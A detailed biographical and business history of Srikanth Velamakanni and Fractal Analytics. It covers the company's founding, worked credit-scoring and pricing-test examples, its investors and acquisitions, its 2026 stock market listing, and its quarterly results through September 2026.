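# Srikanth Velamakanni: his career from IIT Delhi and IIM Ahmedabad to Fractal Analytics

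## Education, banking and the founding of Fractal, 1992 to 2004

Srikanth Velamakanni is an Indian technology executive who co-founded Fractal Analytics, a Mumbai company that builds AI and data-analysis systems for large businesses. He is its group chief executive and executive vice-chairman and also chairs Nasscom, India's technology industry association, according to Fractal's *Srikanth Velamakanni*. A group of business-school friends started the company in a Mumbai flat, and it listed on the Indian stock exchanges 26 years later, in February 2026.

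### Education and banking

Velamakanni studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, a public engineering university that admits students through a highly competitive national exam. IIT Delhi's *Mr. Srikanth Velamakanni*, a page on an alumni award, dates his B.Tech to 1996, so he would have entered in 1992 if he finished the four-year course on time. He then attended the Indian Institute of Management (IIM) Ahmedabad, a public business school that is about as hard to get into, and graduated in 1998 with a postgraduate diploma in management, the Indian equivalent of an MBA.

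Velamakanni has said that the entrance tests attracted him more than the careers they led to. He gave his fullest account of these years in about 2022 to a business-school classmate, the venture investor Sajith Pai, in *Srikanth Velamakanni on the inventor’s curse, becoming comfortable with criticism*. He described himself there as a middling engineering student with grades of about 7 out of 10. He liked mathematics but spent much of his time on humanities courses. Psychology interested him most, especially how people make decisions.

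His banking career was short. According to a press profile from about 2008 on Fractal's website, he joined the structured debt department of ANZ Investment Bank in 1998. Structured debt is lending built around a particular asset or stream of income. One of his fields was aircraft finance, in which the aeroplane secures the loan and the airline's payments for its use repay the lenders. Another client was Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

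He then moved to the structured products group at ICICI, a large Indian lender, where he worked with Pranay Agrawal, a fellow Ahmedabad graduate. In 1999 the two worked on what the profile calls India's first collateralised bond obligation, in which a bank pools the bonds of many companies and sells claims on the pool in layers. Investors in the top layer are paid first, while those in the bottom layer absorb the first losses in return for a higher yield. To price the layers, the bank has to estimate how likely companies are to default, both individually and together. Fractal's first product dealt with the same kind of question about personal borrowers.

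Fractal was incorporated on 28 March 2000, barely two years after Velamakanni received his diploma from Ahmedabad. By then he had worked for two employers and had some training in the mathematics of credit, but almost no track record that a client could check.

### Six friends and no plan

Velamakanni grew up intending never to start a business. His father, who faced bribes and threats while handling purchasing for an oil company in Assam, used to say that "honest businessman" was an oxymoron. Velamakanni told Pai that he believed this, and that he also thought only rich people could fund a company. He planned a career in a multinational.

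By his own account, two things changed his mind. During a summer internship at ICICI Securities he came across Infosys, the Indian software company, and soon afterwards its co-founder Narayana Murthy gave a lecture to Velamakanni's business ethics class about building a company around values. Then, in the boom of 1999 and 2000, he watched start-ups raise venture capital from strangers. On 15 August 1999, at a McDonald's in Mumbai, he told a friend that he would start a business by the end of the year. He had no plan, and he later called the announcement "empty bravado".

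Velamakanni told Kunal Jain in 2014, in *Interview with Industry expert, Mr. Srikanth Velamakanni, CEO, Fractal Analytics*, that he and his co-founders left their jobs first and then looked for an idea. Fractal's company timeline, *Straight from the heart*, dates the start to 9 February 2000. The company was incorporated on 28 March, three days before the end of the Indian fiscal year.

Most accounts name five founders: Velamakanni, Agrawal, Nirmal Palaparthi, Pradeep Suryanarayan and Ramakrishna Reddy. Business India's *AI puts Fractal Analytics on top* lists these five and reports that three of them left early. The company's own timeline is more exact and lists a sixth founder, Nilanjan Ray, who left in 2001. Reddy and Suryanarayan stayed for seven years, until 2007, and Palaparthi for twelve, until 2012, so "early" is imprecise. Velamakanni told Pai that the group started with seven people,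 then fell to six, and was down to five after a year. Most accounts probably give five because that was the size of the team that did the first paid work.

According to The Ken's *Fractal’s Srikanth Velamakanni on surviving before thriving*, Velamakanni and five friends each put in ₹2 lakh (₹200,000) to start Fractal, so together they would have raised ₹12 lakh. AJuniorVC's *Can 25,000 Cr Fractal Take Enterprise AI from India Globally?* (2025) also gives the ₹2 lakh figure, but it lists five founders and a start in 2001, which the incorporation record rules out.

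### From shoppers to companies

Fractal first set out to help consumers make better choices about what to buy, Velamakanni said in a 2024 Dataquest interview, *There is a price to be paid to be the first*. AJuniorVC describes the plan as a consumer dot-com that failed within months, when the internet bubble burst and investors withdrew. Ten years before the Dataquest interview, he told Jain that the founders had considered going into information technology services until industry veterans warned them that a newcomer without a speciality would struggle. Both accounts could be true, since the founders had resigned from their jobs before settling on an idea, but Velamakanni has not said which plan came first.

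The founders then decided that their strengths were mathematics and finance. Some of them had also worked on handwriting and face recognition at college. They turned to helping companies use their own data and statistical models to make better decisions, such as whom to lend to or what price to charge. This business is now known as enterprise analytics. Velamakanni used to explain it to students by comparing it to driving to work. A commuter learns how long each signal and junction takes, adjusts when to leave, and refines the estimate with every trip. A company can learn from its customer records in the same way.

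Selling this was slow. Companies wondered what a few young MBAs could tell them that their own staff did not know, and Fractal took almost a year to bill its first client, according to the profile on its site. The founders worked and slept in a one-bedroom flat. They slept on the floor at first, and later across rows of chairs when desks had filled the bedroom as well.

### The ICICI scorecard

They began with their former employers. One of Velamakanni's IIT classmates worked in ICICI's consumer lending business, which was growing quickly and had no reliable way to judge applicants. The business was trying to adapt models from Fair Isaac, the American credit-scoring company, but those models reflected the behaviour of American borrowers. Velamakanni told Pai that Fair Isaac had no Indian data and no interest in building models from it.

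ICICI asked whether Fractal had done such work before, and the founders admitted that they had not. They offered to research the subject and return with proof that they understood it. They wrote a 32-page paper comparing the strengths and weaknesses of the known credit-scoring techniques. Velamakanni told Pai that the paper took three or four weeks, but told Jain that it took a couple of months. ICICI liked the paper but still would not pay, so Fractal built the model for free, on condition that ICICI would recommend the company if the model worked and consider it for later projects. Building the model took another two or three months.

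Fractal delivered a credit scorecard, a statistical model that turns facts about a loan applicant into points that predict repayment. Analysts usually build a scorecard from old loans whose outcomes the bank already knows. For example, a hypothetical bank might have 10,000 finished personal loans, of which borrowers repaid 9,000 and defaulted on 1,000. The overall odds of repayment are then 9 to 1. The analyst takes one fact from the application form, sorts the loans into bands by that fact and works out the odds in each band.

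| Years in current job (illustrative) | Repaid | Defaulted | Odds of repayment | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 1,600 | 400 | 4 to 1 | −23 |
| 1 to 5 | 4,500 | 500 | 9 to 1 | 0 |
| Over 5 | 2,900 | 100 | 29 to 1 | +34 |

The analyst picks a convenient scale for the points, here one on which every 20 points double the odds. A band gets 20 × log₂(odds in the band ÷ odds overall) points, which for the longest-serving workers is 20 × log₂(29 ÷ 9), or about 34. Odds multiply, so the formula uses a logarithm to turn them into points that a clerk or a simple program can add.

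The analyst assigns points to other facts in the same way. A salary account with the bank might be worth +15 points and the lack of one −10, while a monthly instalment below 30% of income might be worth +12 and one above half of income −30. Every applicant starts from 200 points, which represents the average odds of 9 to 1. A woman with seven years in her job, no account and an instalment above half her income scores 200 + 34 − 10 − 30 = 194. Her odds are about 7 to 1, a 12% chance of default. A man with two years in his job, an account and an instalment below 30% of his income scores 200 + 0 + 15 + 12 = 227. His odds are about 23 to 1, a 4% chance of default.

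The bank still has to choose a cut-off. If it earns ₹4,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses ₹50,000 on a default, it needs at least 12.5 good loans for each bad one to break even, which corresponds to a score of about 210 on this scale. With that cut-off, it lends to the man and refuses the woman, though a loan officer impressed by her seven years with one employer might well have done the opposite.

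Facts such as income and length of service overlap, so a scorecard that added up separately calculated points would count some of the evidence twice. Analysts usually avoid this by fitting all the points together with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. When Velamakanni described Fractal's early work to Dataquest, the techniques he listed included regression and decision trees.

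Once the points exist, a computer can score an application in moments. NASSCOM's *Leader Talk* (2017) gives the example of a shopper who applies for a loan, gets an answer quickly and takes a television home. Velamakanni claimed to Jain that the ICICI model, which predicted default on personal loans, was the first statistical credit scorecard built in India. His statement to Dataquest that Fractal was the first analytics company of its kind in the world is much harder to accept, since ICICI was already using an older American competitor's products when he arrived.

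### The car-loan customers

His favourite illustration of what such models can find comes from a later job, in about 2008, for an American car lender that wanted help collecting overdue payments. When a borrower has stopped paying for long enough, the lender charges off the loan, or books the debt as a loss, and sells the car. Most people would assume that a borrower who was behind for many months before the charge-off is a worse risk than one who defaulted quickly.

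Fractal's analysts instead found that the longer a borrower had struggled before the charge-off, the better the lender's chances of recovering money on a future loan. Their explanation, after checking the finding, was that the slow defaulters had wanted to keep the car and had scraped together payments for as long as they could, while the quick ones had bought rashly and given up. A scorecard would therefore add points for a long delinquency before a charge-off, where a human judge would deduct them. Velamakanni gave no figures in the profile, so the size of the effect is unknown. The comparison covers only people who had already defaulted, so it gives no reason to prefer them to borrowers who always paid on time.

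### Other early clients

The founders approached other banks with ICICI's recommendation. HDFC Bank, another large Indian lender, took 18 months to agree, and Velamakanni told Pai that winning over a bank could require 15 to 20 meetings. For HDFC Bank, Fractal built what Velamakanni calls a debit scorecard, which uses activity in a customer's current and savings accounts to estimate how that customer would handle a loan. This suits India, where many people have a bank account but no history of borrowing. He says that the bank changed its strategy as a result, signing up depositors first and lending to them afterwards, and that it soon became Fractal's largest client.

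Citibank was more sceptical. Its managers told the founders that a large team of PhDs in New York already built such models. Fractal proposed a contest in which Citibank would provide data, pay nothing and compare the results. The task was to predict which credit card customers would take a personal loan. Fractal's model also estimated how they would respond to different prices, although Citibank had tried few price levels and the data were limited. By Velamakanni's account in Jain, Citibank conceded that Fractal had beaten its own team. Fractal took on several of these "challenge projects", in which the client paid only for results.

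Two other projects took the company beyond consumer credit. One was a model that used share prices to estimate the risk of corporate default. A falling share price is often an early sign that a firm's value is sinking towards the level of its debts, so an analyst can simulate many possible paths for the price and count how often the firm fails. Velamakanni says the results were better than the ratings of Moody's and S&P, which he considered backward-looking, but he gave Jain no test or figures to support this.

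The other client was Hindustan Lever, the Indian arm of the consumer goods company Unilever. Its chief economist gave Fractal panel data, which record the purchases of a fixed group of households over time, and asked what he was missing. Fractal studied whether households were switching brands or dropping products as the economy slowed. Velamakanni told Jain that this work took place in 2001. In 2024 he told Dataquest about helping Unilever through the 2008 recession, which may have been a second project, or he may have misremembered.

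### Two new names and a first investor

The company's legal names give a rough check on a story that otherwise rests mostly on interviews. The founders registered it as Fractal Communications Limited. It became Fractal Technologies Limited on 28 March 2001, a year to the day after incorporation, and Fractal Analytics Limited on 7 May 2004. In the notice for its share sale, Fractal Analytics (2026) says it made both changes to align its name with the business. The first change fits the interviews, in which the original plan was over within a year. The second came about three years after the work for Hindustan Lever, so the founders were selling analytics well before they added the word to the company's name.

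Fractal also raised its first outside money in 2004, from Gulu Mirchandani, whose company made Onida televisions, and Gita Mirchandani. The venture capital that had helped persuade Velamakanni to start a company had dried up by the time he needed it. He recalls sending the business plan to nearly all of some 300 funds after the dot-com crash, and most never replied. The Mirchandanis invested ₹2.75 crore, according to Fractal's timeline. At the 2004 exchange rate of about ₹45 to the dollar, that was a little over US$600,000, close to AJuniorVC's figure. Velamakanni's own figure of about $400,000 uses the weaker rupee of 2022. He told Pai that the Mirchandanis trusted the team more than the idea. Their investment was more than twenty times what the founders had put in, but he estimated that it would not have paid for one salesperson in the United States.

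## Running Fractal under private investors, 2005 to 2022

Fractal's founders had several Indian lenders as clients and assumed that the same models would sell easily in the United States. Velamakanni told Pai that when he and Agrawal made the first sales trip, American companies said they had done such work five years earlier. Fractal set up in the country anyway, in about 2005. By 2006 Velamakanni and Agrawal were working from New York, while Palaparthi and Suryanarayan were in Singapore and Reddy was in Mumbai.

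### Selling to large American companies

After the failed trip, the two drew a triangle on a board, with business advice, analytics and technology at its corners. They thought consulting firms would always beat them at business advice and IT companies at technology, so Fractal had to win by offering more sophisticated analytics. They then learned to sell by trial and error, and many of their bets on sales failed. But an early recruit, whom Velamakanni calls only Matt, became the company's best salesperson and was still on its executive team about 15 years later.

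They also pursued only large companies, those with at least US$10 billion in revenue, a market value of US$20 billion or 30 million consumers, which left a list of 250 to 300. They did so partly because a small percentage improvement is worth more to a larger company. In a 2015 interview on Fractal's website, Velamakanni described the pitch as making every decision better by "a few basis points", or hundredths of a percentage point. Five basis points of revenue are worth US$5 million a year to a company with sales of US$10 billion, but only US$5,000 to one with sales of US$10 million. By 2013 almost all of Fractal's revenue came from the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to ITPro Today's *Fractal Gets $25 Million for Big Data Analytics* (2013).

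Most of these clients made packaged goods or sold financial services and insurance. Fractal's analysts worked for them project by project, and the company gradually added software. Customer Genomics helped marketers decide which offer to send to which customer, Concordia reconciled data that arrived in different formats, and Trial Run let a company test a change in part of its business before rolling it out everywhere.

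In a hypothetical example, a chain of 1,000 shops is deciding whether to cut the price of a shampoo from US$5.00 to US$4.50. Each bottle costs the chain US$2.50, so the cut would reduce its profit per bottle from US$2.50 to US$2.00. To test the cut, the chain lowers the price in 40 shops and compares them with 40 similar shops.

| Bottles sold per shop per week (illustrative) | Before | During the test |
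|---|---|---|
| Shops with the price cut | 200 | 255 |
| Comparison shops | 200 | 210 |

The first row shows weekly profit per shop rising from US$500 to US$510, but this doesn't show that the cut raised profit, since sales also rose in the comparison shops, perhaps because of the season. Without the cut, the test shops would probably have sold 210 bottles too, for a profit of US$525. The cut therefore loses about US$15 per shop per week, or US$15,000 across the chain, and the manager should reject it or test a smaller one. In practice, the analyst would also check that a gap this large was unlikely to arise by chance among 40 shops.

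### Who ran the company, and when

Some profiles list Velamakanni as chief executive from 2006 to 2016, while others date his tenure from 2000. According to his official Fractal biography, he has been a director since the company was incorporated in 2000, but by his own account it had no chief executive for its first six years. The founders ran it as equals until their investor told them to choose a leader.

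The five remaining founders met in London in 2006 to do so. On the flight from Newark, Velamakanni and Agrawal agreed to back Reddy, who had the most work experience and lived in Mumbai, where much of the staff was. Reddy turned the job down as soon as they landed because he did not want to spend his time answering to investors. Velamakanni and Agrawal then both stood for the job, and the other three voted for Velamakanni.

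Six months later his fellow founders asked to go back to an equal partnership or split the company. The investors refused a split. Velamakanni told Pai that he blamed the others for almost two years before he saw that his own ego was part of the problem and apologised. If his timing is right, the apology came after Reddy and Suryanarayan had left in 2007. Several venture capital firms, including Nexus Venture Partners, offered terms on condition that the founders settle their quarrel, but by the time they did, the global financial crisis had begun.

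Velamakanni has been group chief executive and executive vice-chairman since 2 November 2016, when Fractal (2016) announced a new structure with four businesses. Agrawal, until then chief client officer, replaced him as chief executive of Fractal Analytics, the core business that served Fortune 500 companies. The other three were Customer Genomics with Trial Run; Cuddle.ai, an assistant that answers executives' questions about their company's data; and Qure.ai, which reads medical scans. Velamakanni became responsible for all four businesses, for acquisitions and for the group's long-term future.

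This division of roles was still in place in Fractal's *Annual Report 2024-25*, with Agrawal as chief executive of Fractal and Velamakanni leading a group made up of Fractal.ai, the main business, and Fractal Alpha, which holds the newer ventures. Velamakanni is vice-chairman because the chair has gone to investors' representatives: Chinta Bhagat of Khazanah, Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund, held it in early 2019, and Puneet Bhatia of the American private equity firm TPG held it in the 2025 report. The dates 2006 to 2016 are therefore right for Velamakanni's time as chief executive of Fractal Analytics, and 2000 for his seat on the board.

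### The investors

After the Mirchandani family's investment in 2004, Fractal raised no large sum for nine years and funded its growth from profits. The founders' quarrel was one reason, but some investors also doubted that a services business could grow large. One investor, who had been ahead of Velamakanni at engineering college, spent a day at the Mumbai office and then told him that his investment firm liked the business but not Velamakanni himself. The investor thought that Fractal depended too much on Velamakanni and that he could not make it bigger.

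| Date | Investor | Amount | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Mirchandani family | ₹2.75 crore | Unknown |
| Unknown | Remala family | Unknown | Unknown |
| June 2013 | TA Associates | US$25 million | Minority |
| 2014 and 2015 | Aimia | Unknown | Unknown |
| May 2016 | Khazanah | Up to US$100 million | Largest shareholder |
| January 2019 | Apax | US$200 million | About 45% |
| January 2022 | TPG | US$360 million | Minority |

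TA Associates, a Boston private equity firm, took a board seat with its stake, as Fractal (2013) announced. Fractal was already profitable, so it could spend the money on expansion. Velamakanni said in 2015 that the money had paid for a Bengaluru office and better products and left a reserve for acquisitions. Under a partnership signed in August 2014 with Aimia, which runs customer loyalty schemes, Fractal would build products with Aimia's large store of customer data.

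Khazanah agreed to invest up to US$100 million to speed up growth and acquisitions, according to Fractal (2016). Inc42 put the company's value at close to US$300 million. If that value included the new money, the full US$100 million would buy about a third of the shares. The timeline on Fractal's website lists the investment under 2017, probably because it fell in the fiscal year that ended in March 2017.

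In the next two rounds, unlike the earlier ones, much of the money went to existing shareholders. Apax, a private equity firm based in London, bought some of its shares from Fractal and some from earlier investors (Apax, 2019). *Fractal Analytics sizes up $200m in funding* (Global Venturing, 2019) reports that the sellers were Khazanah and TA Associates and that the deal valued Fractal at US$500 million. That valuation implies that Apax took a 40% stake, a little below the roughly 45% reported in *TPG invests $360m in India's Fractal* (Niessner, 2022). Fractal planned to spend its share of the money on acquisitions, AI products and research.

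Three years later, TPG bought new shares and part of Apax's holding. Shinde reported in *PE firm TPG invests $360 mn in AI and analytics services firm* that senior managers put the valuation well above US$1 billion. According to Apax's *Fractal announces US$ 360 million investment from TPG* (2022), TPG received two board seats, and it and Apax would both be minority shareholders. Fractal's timeline also records US$41.62 million in 2022 from Quinag Bidco, the company through which Apax held its shares.

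Velamakanni told Pai that Fractal had raised US$675 million since the investor from his old college turned him down. That is close to the US$685 million total of its four largest rounds, but Fractal itself received less because part of the Apax and TPG money went to shareholders who sold their stakes.

Fractal's early investors gained by buying at much lower prices than later ones. Adjusted for later bonus shares, the Remalas, who were early angel investors, paid an average of ₹2 a share, compared with ₹173 for Apax and ₹642 for TPG, according to Fractal's *Abridged Prospectus* (2026).

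The founders gave up most of the company over time. Just before the 2026 listing, Velamakanni, Agrawal and the relatives and entities grouped with them held 18.19%, according to HDFC Securities' *Fractal Analytics Limited*. Business India reported during the pandemic that the two men together held a majority, but this is hard to believe. Apax already had about 45% by then, which would have left less than 5% for the Mirchandanis, employees and everyone else.

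### Acquisitions

In January 2015 Fractal bought Mobius Innovations, a Singapore company founded by Palaparthi, Fractal's former co-founder. Mobius helped brands send personalised promotions to customers' phones, and Velamakanni said it filled a gap in Customer Genomics. Fractal also bought Imagna Analytics, a young artificial intelligence company, that year.

Later purchases added other skills. Fractal bought 4i, a strategy and analytics firm in Chicago, in June 2017. That September it partnered with Final Mile, which applied behavioural science to business problems, and it bought the firm in March 2018. A statistical model can predict which customers will ignore a payment reminder, and behavioural science can help explain why they ignore it and what wording might change their minds. The purchase also suited Velamakanni's old interest in psychology.

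Fractal's timeline lists three more acquisitions in 2021: Neal Analytics, Senseforth.ai and Asper.ai. By then, Velamakanni was describing acquisitions as a skill the company was still learning.

### Qure.ai and the businesses started inside Fractal

Velamakanni traces these ventures to a 2009 television interview with Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Bezos said that Amazon would last because it invented things for customers before they asked and planned up to seven years ahead. In 2012 Fractal set up a research team, Fractal Sciences, and committed to spending up to 12.5% of revenue on research and development, a large share for a company that mostly sold its analysts' time.

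Some of the team's ideas became businesses. Velamakanni wanted them to find outside investors and eventually become independent public companies, and he compared them to children the company would raise and then send to college. He took the structure from Google, which had recently separated its search business from its newer ventures under a parent company, Alphabet.

Qure.ai was one of the first. The idea came out of discussions between Velamakanni and Prashant Warier, a former employee he persuaded to return to Fractal. Its chest X-ray program, qXR, was trained on more than a million X-rays to recognise 15 common abnormalities. It was the first AI tool of its kind to receive CE certification, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. When Covid-19 spread in 2020, a panel of experts reviewed the medical literature for signs of the pneumonia it causes, such as hazy "ground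 glass" patches in the lungs, and the developers adapted qXR to detect them. Doctors could then use the results to help decide which patients needed attention first.

Business India reports that qXR is more than 90% accurate, and Apax reported more than 95% accuracy for Qure.ai's head-scan program. Such figures are hard to interpret on their own. If 50 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, a program that labelled every scan normal would be 95% accurate but miss every bleed. A hospital needs to know what share of real cases the program detects and how often it raises a false alarm.

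Qure.ai met Velamakanni's own standard for success by raising US$16 million in a round led by two outside investors, Sequoia India and MassMutual Ventures. Fractal's other ventures included Theremin.ai, which helps with investment decisions, and Eugenie.ai, which looks for anomalies in fast-moving data. Velamakanni told Pai that Fractal had started seven or eight such businesses and closed a few that did not work.

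### His management ideas and the US$100 million target

Velamakanni says that Fractal first suffered from the inventor's curse of selling an idea before the market was ready for it. This fits its slow early sales to Indian banks, but it does not explain the American trip, which failed because Fractal had arrived late.

He concluded that he should stop trying to convert sceptics and look for people who already believed. This makes sense when raising money, since one willing investor is enough, but it would have worked badly in sales. HDFC Bank, his largest early client, took a long time to persuade.

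Another of his principles is to put the client's interests first, which he admits Fractal once failed to do. In about 2012 he brought in an executive coach, Shreekant Gupte, who told him that Fractal was the most "client-unfriendly" organisation he had ever met. Staff loved the mathematics and blamed clients for failing to use it. Fractal then sought no new clients for a year and concentrated on those it had, and Velamakanni says it still grew well. ITPro Today reported that revenue tripled in the two years to mid-2013, which is consistent with his account, although that period may include months when Fractal was seeking new clients as usual.

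His favourite example is a large client that chose Fractal from 25 candidates in 2006. The client eventually gave Fractal a project worth almost US$1 million, about a tenth of Fractal's revenue, but then asked it to hand the work to another supplier. Fractal spent three or four months on a careful handover. The client gave it other work in compensation and returned the project three or four years later, after finding that the other supplier took three months to do what Fractal did in three weeks. Velamakanni attributes the project's return to putting the client first, but Fractal's speed may have mattered at least as much.

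He applied similar thinking to employees. He and Agrawal had started Fractal at about 25, and they asked why they trusted the bright 25-year-olds they were hiring less than they had trusted themselves. In 2013 they wrote down seven "People Principles", which let staff choose their projects and managers and set their own hours and holidays. Velamakanni says that staff see the same slides as the board.

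In the 2015 interview, Velamakanni aimed for annual revenue of US$100 million by FY17, helped by acquisitions and contracts worth US$10 million to US$30 million each. Fractal almost certainly missed this target. Its revenue in FY22 was ₹1,295 crore, or about US$174 million, according to Pai, and Business India put its average growth over ten years at 35% a year. At that rate, its FY17 revenue would have been about ₹290 crore, or US$43 million.

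Staff numbers support this. Fractal had just over 1,000 people in late 2016. In FY22 it earned roughly US$50,000 per employee, and at that rate 1,000 people would bring in about US$50 million. Fractal probably passed US$100 million around 2020, about three years late. By then Velamakanni had set a new goal of US$1 billion, which Fractal would reach in FY28 if it kept growing at 35% a year from its FY22 level.

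## The stock market listing and the results since, 2022 to 2026

Fractal more than doubled its revenue in the three years after FY22, but its ordinary business made a profit in only one of those years. The figures below come from the company's February 2026 notice announcing the price range for its shares. A crore is ten million.

| Fiscal year | Revenue (₹ crore) | Profit before exceptional items and tax (₹ crore) | Final profit (₹ crore) |
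|---|---|---|---|
| FY23 | 1,985.4 | −210.5 | 194.4 |
| FY24 | 2,196.3 | −25.0 | −54.7 |
| FY25 | 2,765.4 | 211.0 | 220.6 |

In FY23 Fractal reported a final profit of ₹194.4 crore, but it lost ₹210.5 crore before tax and exceptional items, which are large one-off gains or losses reported separately from ordinary business. The loss is the better guide to how Fractal's business did that year. Exceptional items and tax together must have added about ₹405 crore. Much of this may have come from Qure.ai, a medical-scan company that Fractal started and no longer controls, though it still owns 31.5%. When a parent gives up control of a subsidiary, accounting rules make it revalue the shares it keeps and count any increase as profit, even if it receives no cash.

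The ordinary business became profitable in FY25 mainly because staff costs fell from 81% of revenue to 72.5%. At FY25 revenue, that drop saves about ₹235 crore a year, more than half of the improvement since FY23.

### Segments and clients

About 98% of FY25 revenue came from the Fractal.ai segment, which sells AI services and products to large companies. Fractal Alpha contains newer ventures that Fractal runs separately, including Asper.ai, which sells software to consumer goods companies, and Analytics Vidhya, an online community for data scientists.

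Fractal earned 65% of its revenue in the United States in FY25 and 8% in India. The ten largest clients accounted for 54% of the Fractal.ai segment's revenue. Each contributed about ₹145 crore on average, or roughly 5% of the segment's total. Consumer goods and retail clients provided 39% of the segment's revenue, those in technology, media and telecoms 30%, and those in healthcare 14%.

### The share sale

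Fractal filed for a listing in August 2025, planning to sell shares worth ₹4,900 crore. By the time the sale opened on 9 February 2026, it had cut the total by 42%, to about ₹2,834 crore. Just over a third of this was a fresh issue, in which Fractal sold new shares and kept the money. The rest was an offer for sale, in which existing shareholders sold some of their shares. Fractal Analytics (2026) published the final amounts after the sale.

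| Seller | Shares | Amount (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Fractal (new shares) | 11,408,394 | 1,023.5 |
| Apax, through Quinag Bidco | 9,787,777 | 880.9 |
| TPG | 5,000,000 | 450.0 |
| GLM Family Trust | 5,000,000 | 450.0 |
| Remala family | 327,777 | 29.5 |

TPG had paid an average of ₹642 a share, so at the final price of ₹900 it made 40% in about four years, or roughly 9% a year in rupees. The GLM Family Trust, which probably belongs to the Mirchandani family, had received its shares as a gift.

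Neither Velamakanni nor Agrawal sold any shares. Velamakanni kept 8,782,180, worth ₹790 crore at the offer price. His stake fell from 5.5% of the shares in issue before the sale to 5.1% after it, because Fractal had issued new shares. On a fully diluted basis, which also counts about 9.3 million shares that staff could claim under their options, it fell from 5.17% to 4.84%. Press figures for his stake differ partly because of these two ways of counting.

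Some figures also include the shares of other promoters, the legal term for those who founded or control a company. The offer documents name five promoters, including Velamakanni. On the diluted basis, Agrawal held 4.52% after the sale, Chetana Kumar 3.62%, Narendra Kumar Agrawal 3.29% and Rupa Krishnan Agrawal 0.46%. The five together held 16.7%, more than three times Velamakanni's own stake.

Fractal did not meet the market regulator's test of past profits, according to the abridged prospectus from Fractal Analytics (2026), so it had to reserve at least 75% of the main offer for institutions such as mutual funds. Small investors could get no more than 10%. On 6 February, before the public sale opened, 41 institutions took 44% of all the shares on offer.

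| Type of investor | Shares applied for ÷ shares available |
|---|---|
| Institutions | 4.38 |
| Others bidding more than ₹1 million | 1.24 |
| Others bidding ₹200,000 to ₹1 million | 0.86 |
| Small investors | 1.09 |
| Employees | 0.65 |
| Total | 2.80 |

Demand from investors other than institutions was weak. Together they applied for only 7% more shares than Fractal had set aside for them, and employees left about a third of theirs unclaimed despite a discount of ₹85 a share. On 16 February the shares first traded on the National Stock Exchange at ₹876, 2.7% below the offer price.

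### The valuation

At ₹900 a share, Fractal was worth about ₹15,480 crore. Its diluted profit for FY25 was ₹13.36 a share, so buyers were paying about ₹67 for each rupee of annual profit. The equivalent figure for the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies, was about ₹22.

The press reported higher price-to-earnings ratios because it used more recent profits. Fractal earned ₹70.9 crore in the six months to September 2025. Doubling this gives ₹141.8 crore a year, so a valuation of ₹15,480 crore is about 109 times earnings.

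That calculation assumes that the second half of the year matched the first, but Fractal's second half was much better. It earned ₹100 crore in the December quarter (Fractal Analytics, *Fractal Q3 FY2026 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026) and ₹115.8 crore in the March quarter (Fractal Analytics, *Fractal Reports Profit Growth of 109% for Q4*). The offer price was therefore about 54 times the profit for FY26. The multiple would be somewhat higher without the ₹50 crore of expected tax savings from past losses in the United States that Fractal recorded in the December quarter.

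### Investors' doubts and Velamakanni's answers

A company valued at 67 times its earnings has to grow quickly for years to justify the price, and Fractal's growth had slowed. On the March 2026 call, its first with analysts after the listing, Velamakanni said that revenue had grown 30% a year over the past ten years and that he expected growth to speed up. But between FY23 and FY26, revenue grew about 18% a year. Growth of more than 50% in FY23 raised the ten-year average considerably.

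An analyst from Kotak Securities asked Velamakanni to explain the gap. He blamed the American tariff announcements of April 2025, which had led consumer goods companies to delay spending, and said that the rest of the business had grown by about 26%. By July the weakness was in technology, media and telecoms, where revenue had fallen by 22% in a year. Without that industry, he said, growth would have been 37% (*Fractal Q1 FY2027 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). Any company's growth looks better without a weak division, so investors can learn little about Fractal as a whole from either figure. He was more candid about the cause in July, saying that large technology companies were spending on data centres and limiting other spending, but that Fractal's own execution was mostly to blame.

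Another doubt was whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would sell AI agents directly to Fractal's clients. Velamakanni replied that Fractal does not compete with them on underlying models, and that its products improve whenever a better model comes out. Both companies are Fractal's partners, and five of its largest deals in the June quarter came through a partner. But a partner that brings Fractal work today could decide to do more of that work itself.

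Analysts also asked whether AI would shrink the work that Fractal sells. Velamakanni agreed that some of it would disappear, including dashboards and one-off analyses, and that a year's work might take a month. He argued that demand would grow much faster, with perhaps 1,000 such deals where there had been ten. If prices fell in proportion to the time taken, Fractal would need twelve times as many jobs to keep its revenue steady, so a hundredfold increase would be more than enough. The results so far show no such increase. In the June quarter, revenue at constant exchange rates was up 9% on a year earlier and down 0.4% on the previous quarter.

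He made his boldest statement about AI in November, with the next results. He said AI models were improving so fast that within a few quarters it would be "irresponsible and downright risky" for companies to leave their most important decisions unchanged. Fractal sells such changes, so he has an obvious interest in persuading companies to make them.

### Results to September 2026

| Quarter ended | Revenue (₹ crore) | Growth on a year earlier | Growth in constant currency | Profit (₹ crore) |
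|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 854 | 21% | 14% | 100 |
| March 2026 | 886 | About 17% | Unknown | 116 |
| June 2026 | 912.5 | 20% | 9% | 72 |
| September 2026 | 956.5 | 20% | 10% | 79.2 |

In the September quarter, Fractal's revenue passed US$100 million for the first time. Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics posts first $100 mn revenue quarter* (2026) reports that profit more than doubled from ₹33.2 crore a year earlier. However, the year-earlier quarter was unusually weak, and the latest profit was still well below those of the December and March quarters. Fractal Analytics' *Fractal delivers its first ever $100 million revenue quarter* (2026) reports in its headline that EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) grew 71%.

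The growth rates differ because Fractal earns more than 90% of its revenue in foreign currencies and reports it in rupees. If a client pays US$1 million in both years and the dollar rises from ₹87 to ₹95, Fractal's revenue from that client rises by about 9% in rupees. Constant-currency growth, which excludes this effect, was about 10% in the September quarter, so the weaker rupee accounts for roughly half of the reported 20%.

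The rupee's fall also helped margins, because Fractal pays many of its costs in rupees. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its work, rose by 0.29 percentage points in the year to the June quarter. Ashwath Bhat, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the weaker rupee had added 2.73 points. Without it, the margin would have fallen by about 2.4 points, mainly because of pay rises and hiring for future growth. Bhat, who had held the post for five and a half years, left the company after that call for personal reasons.

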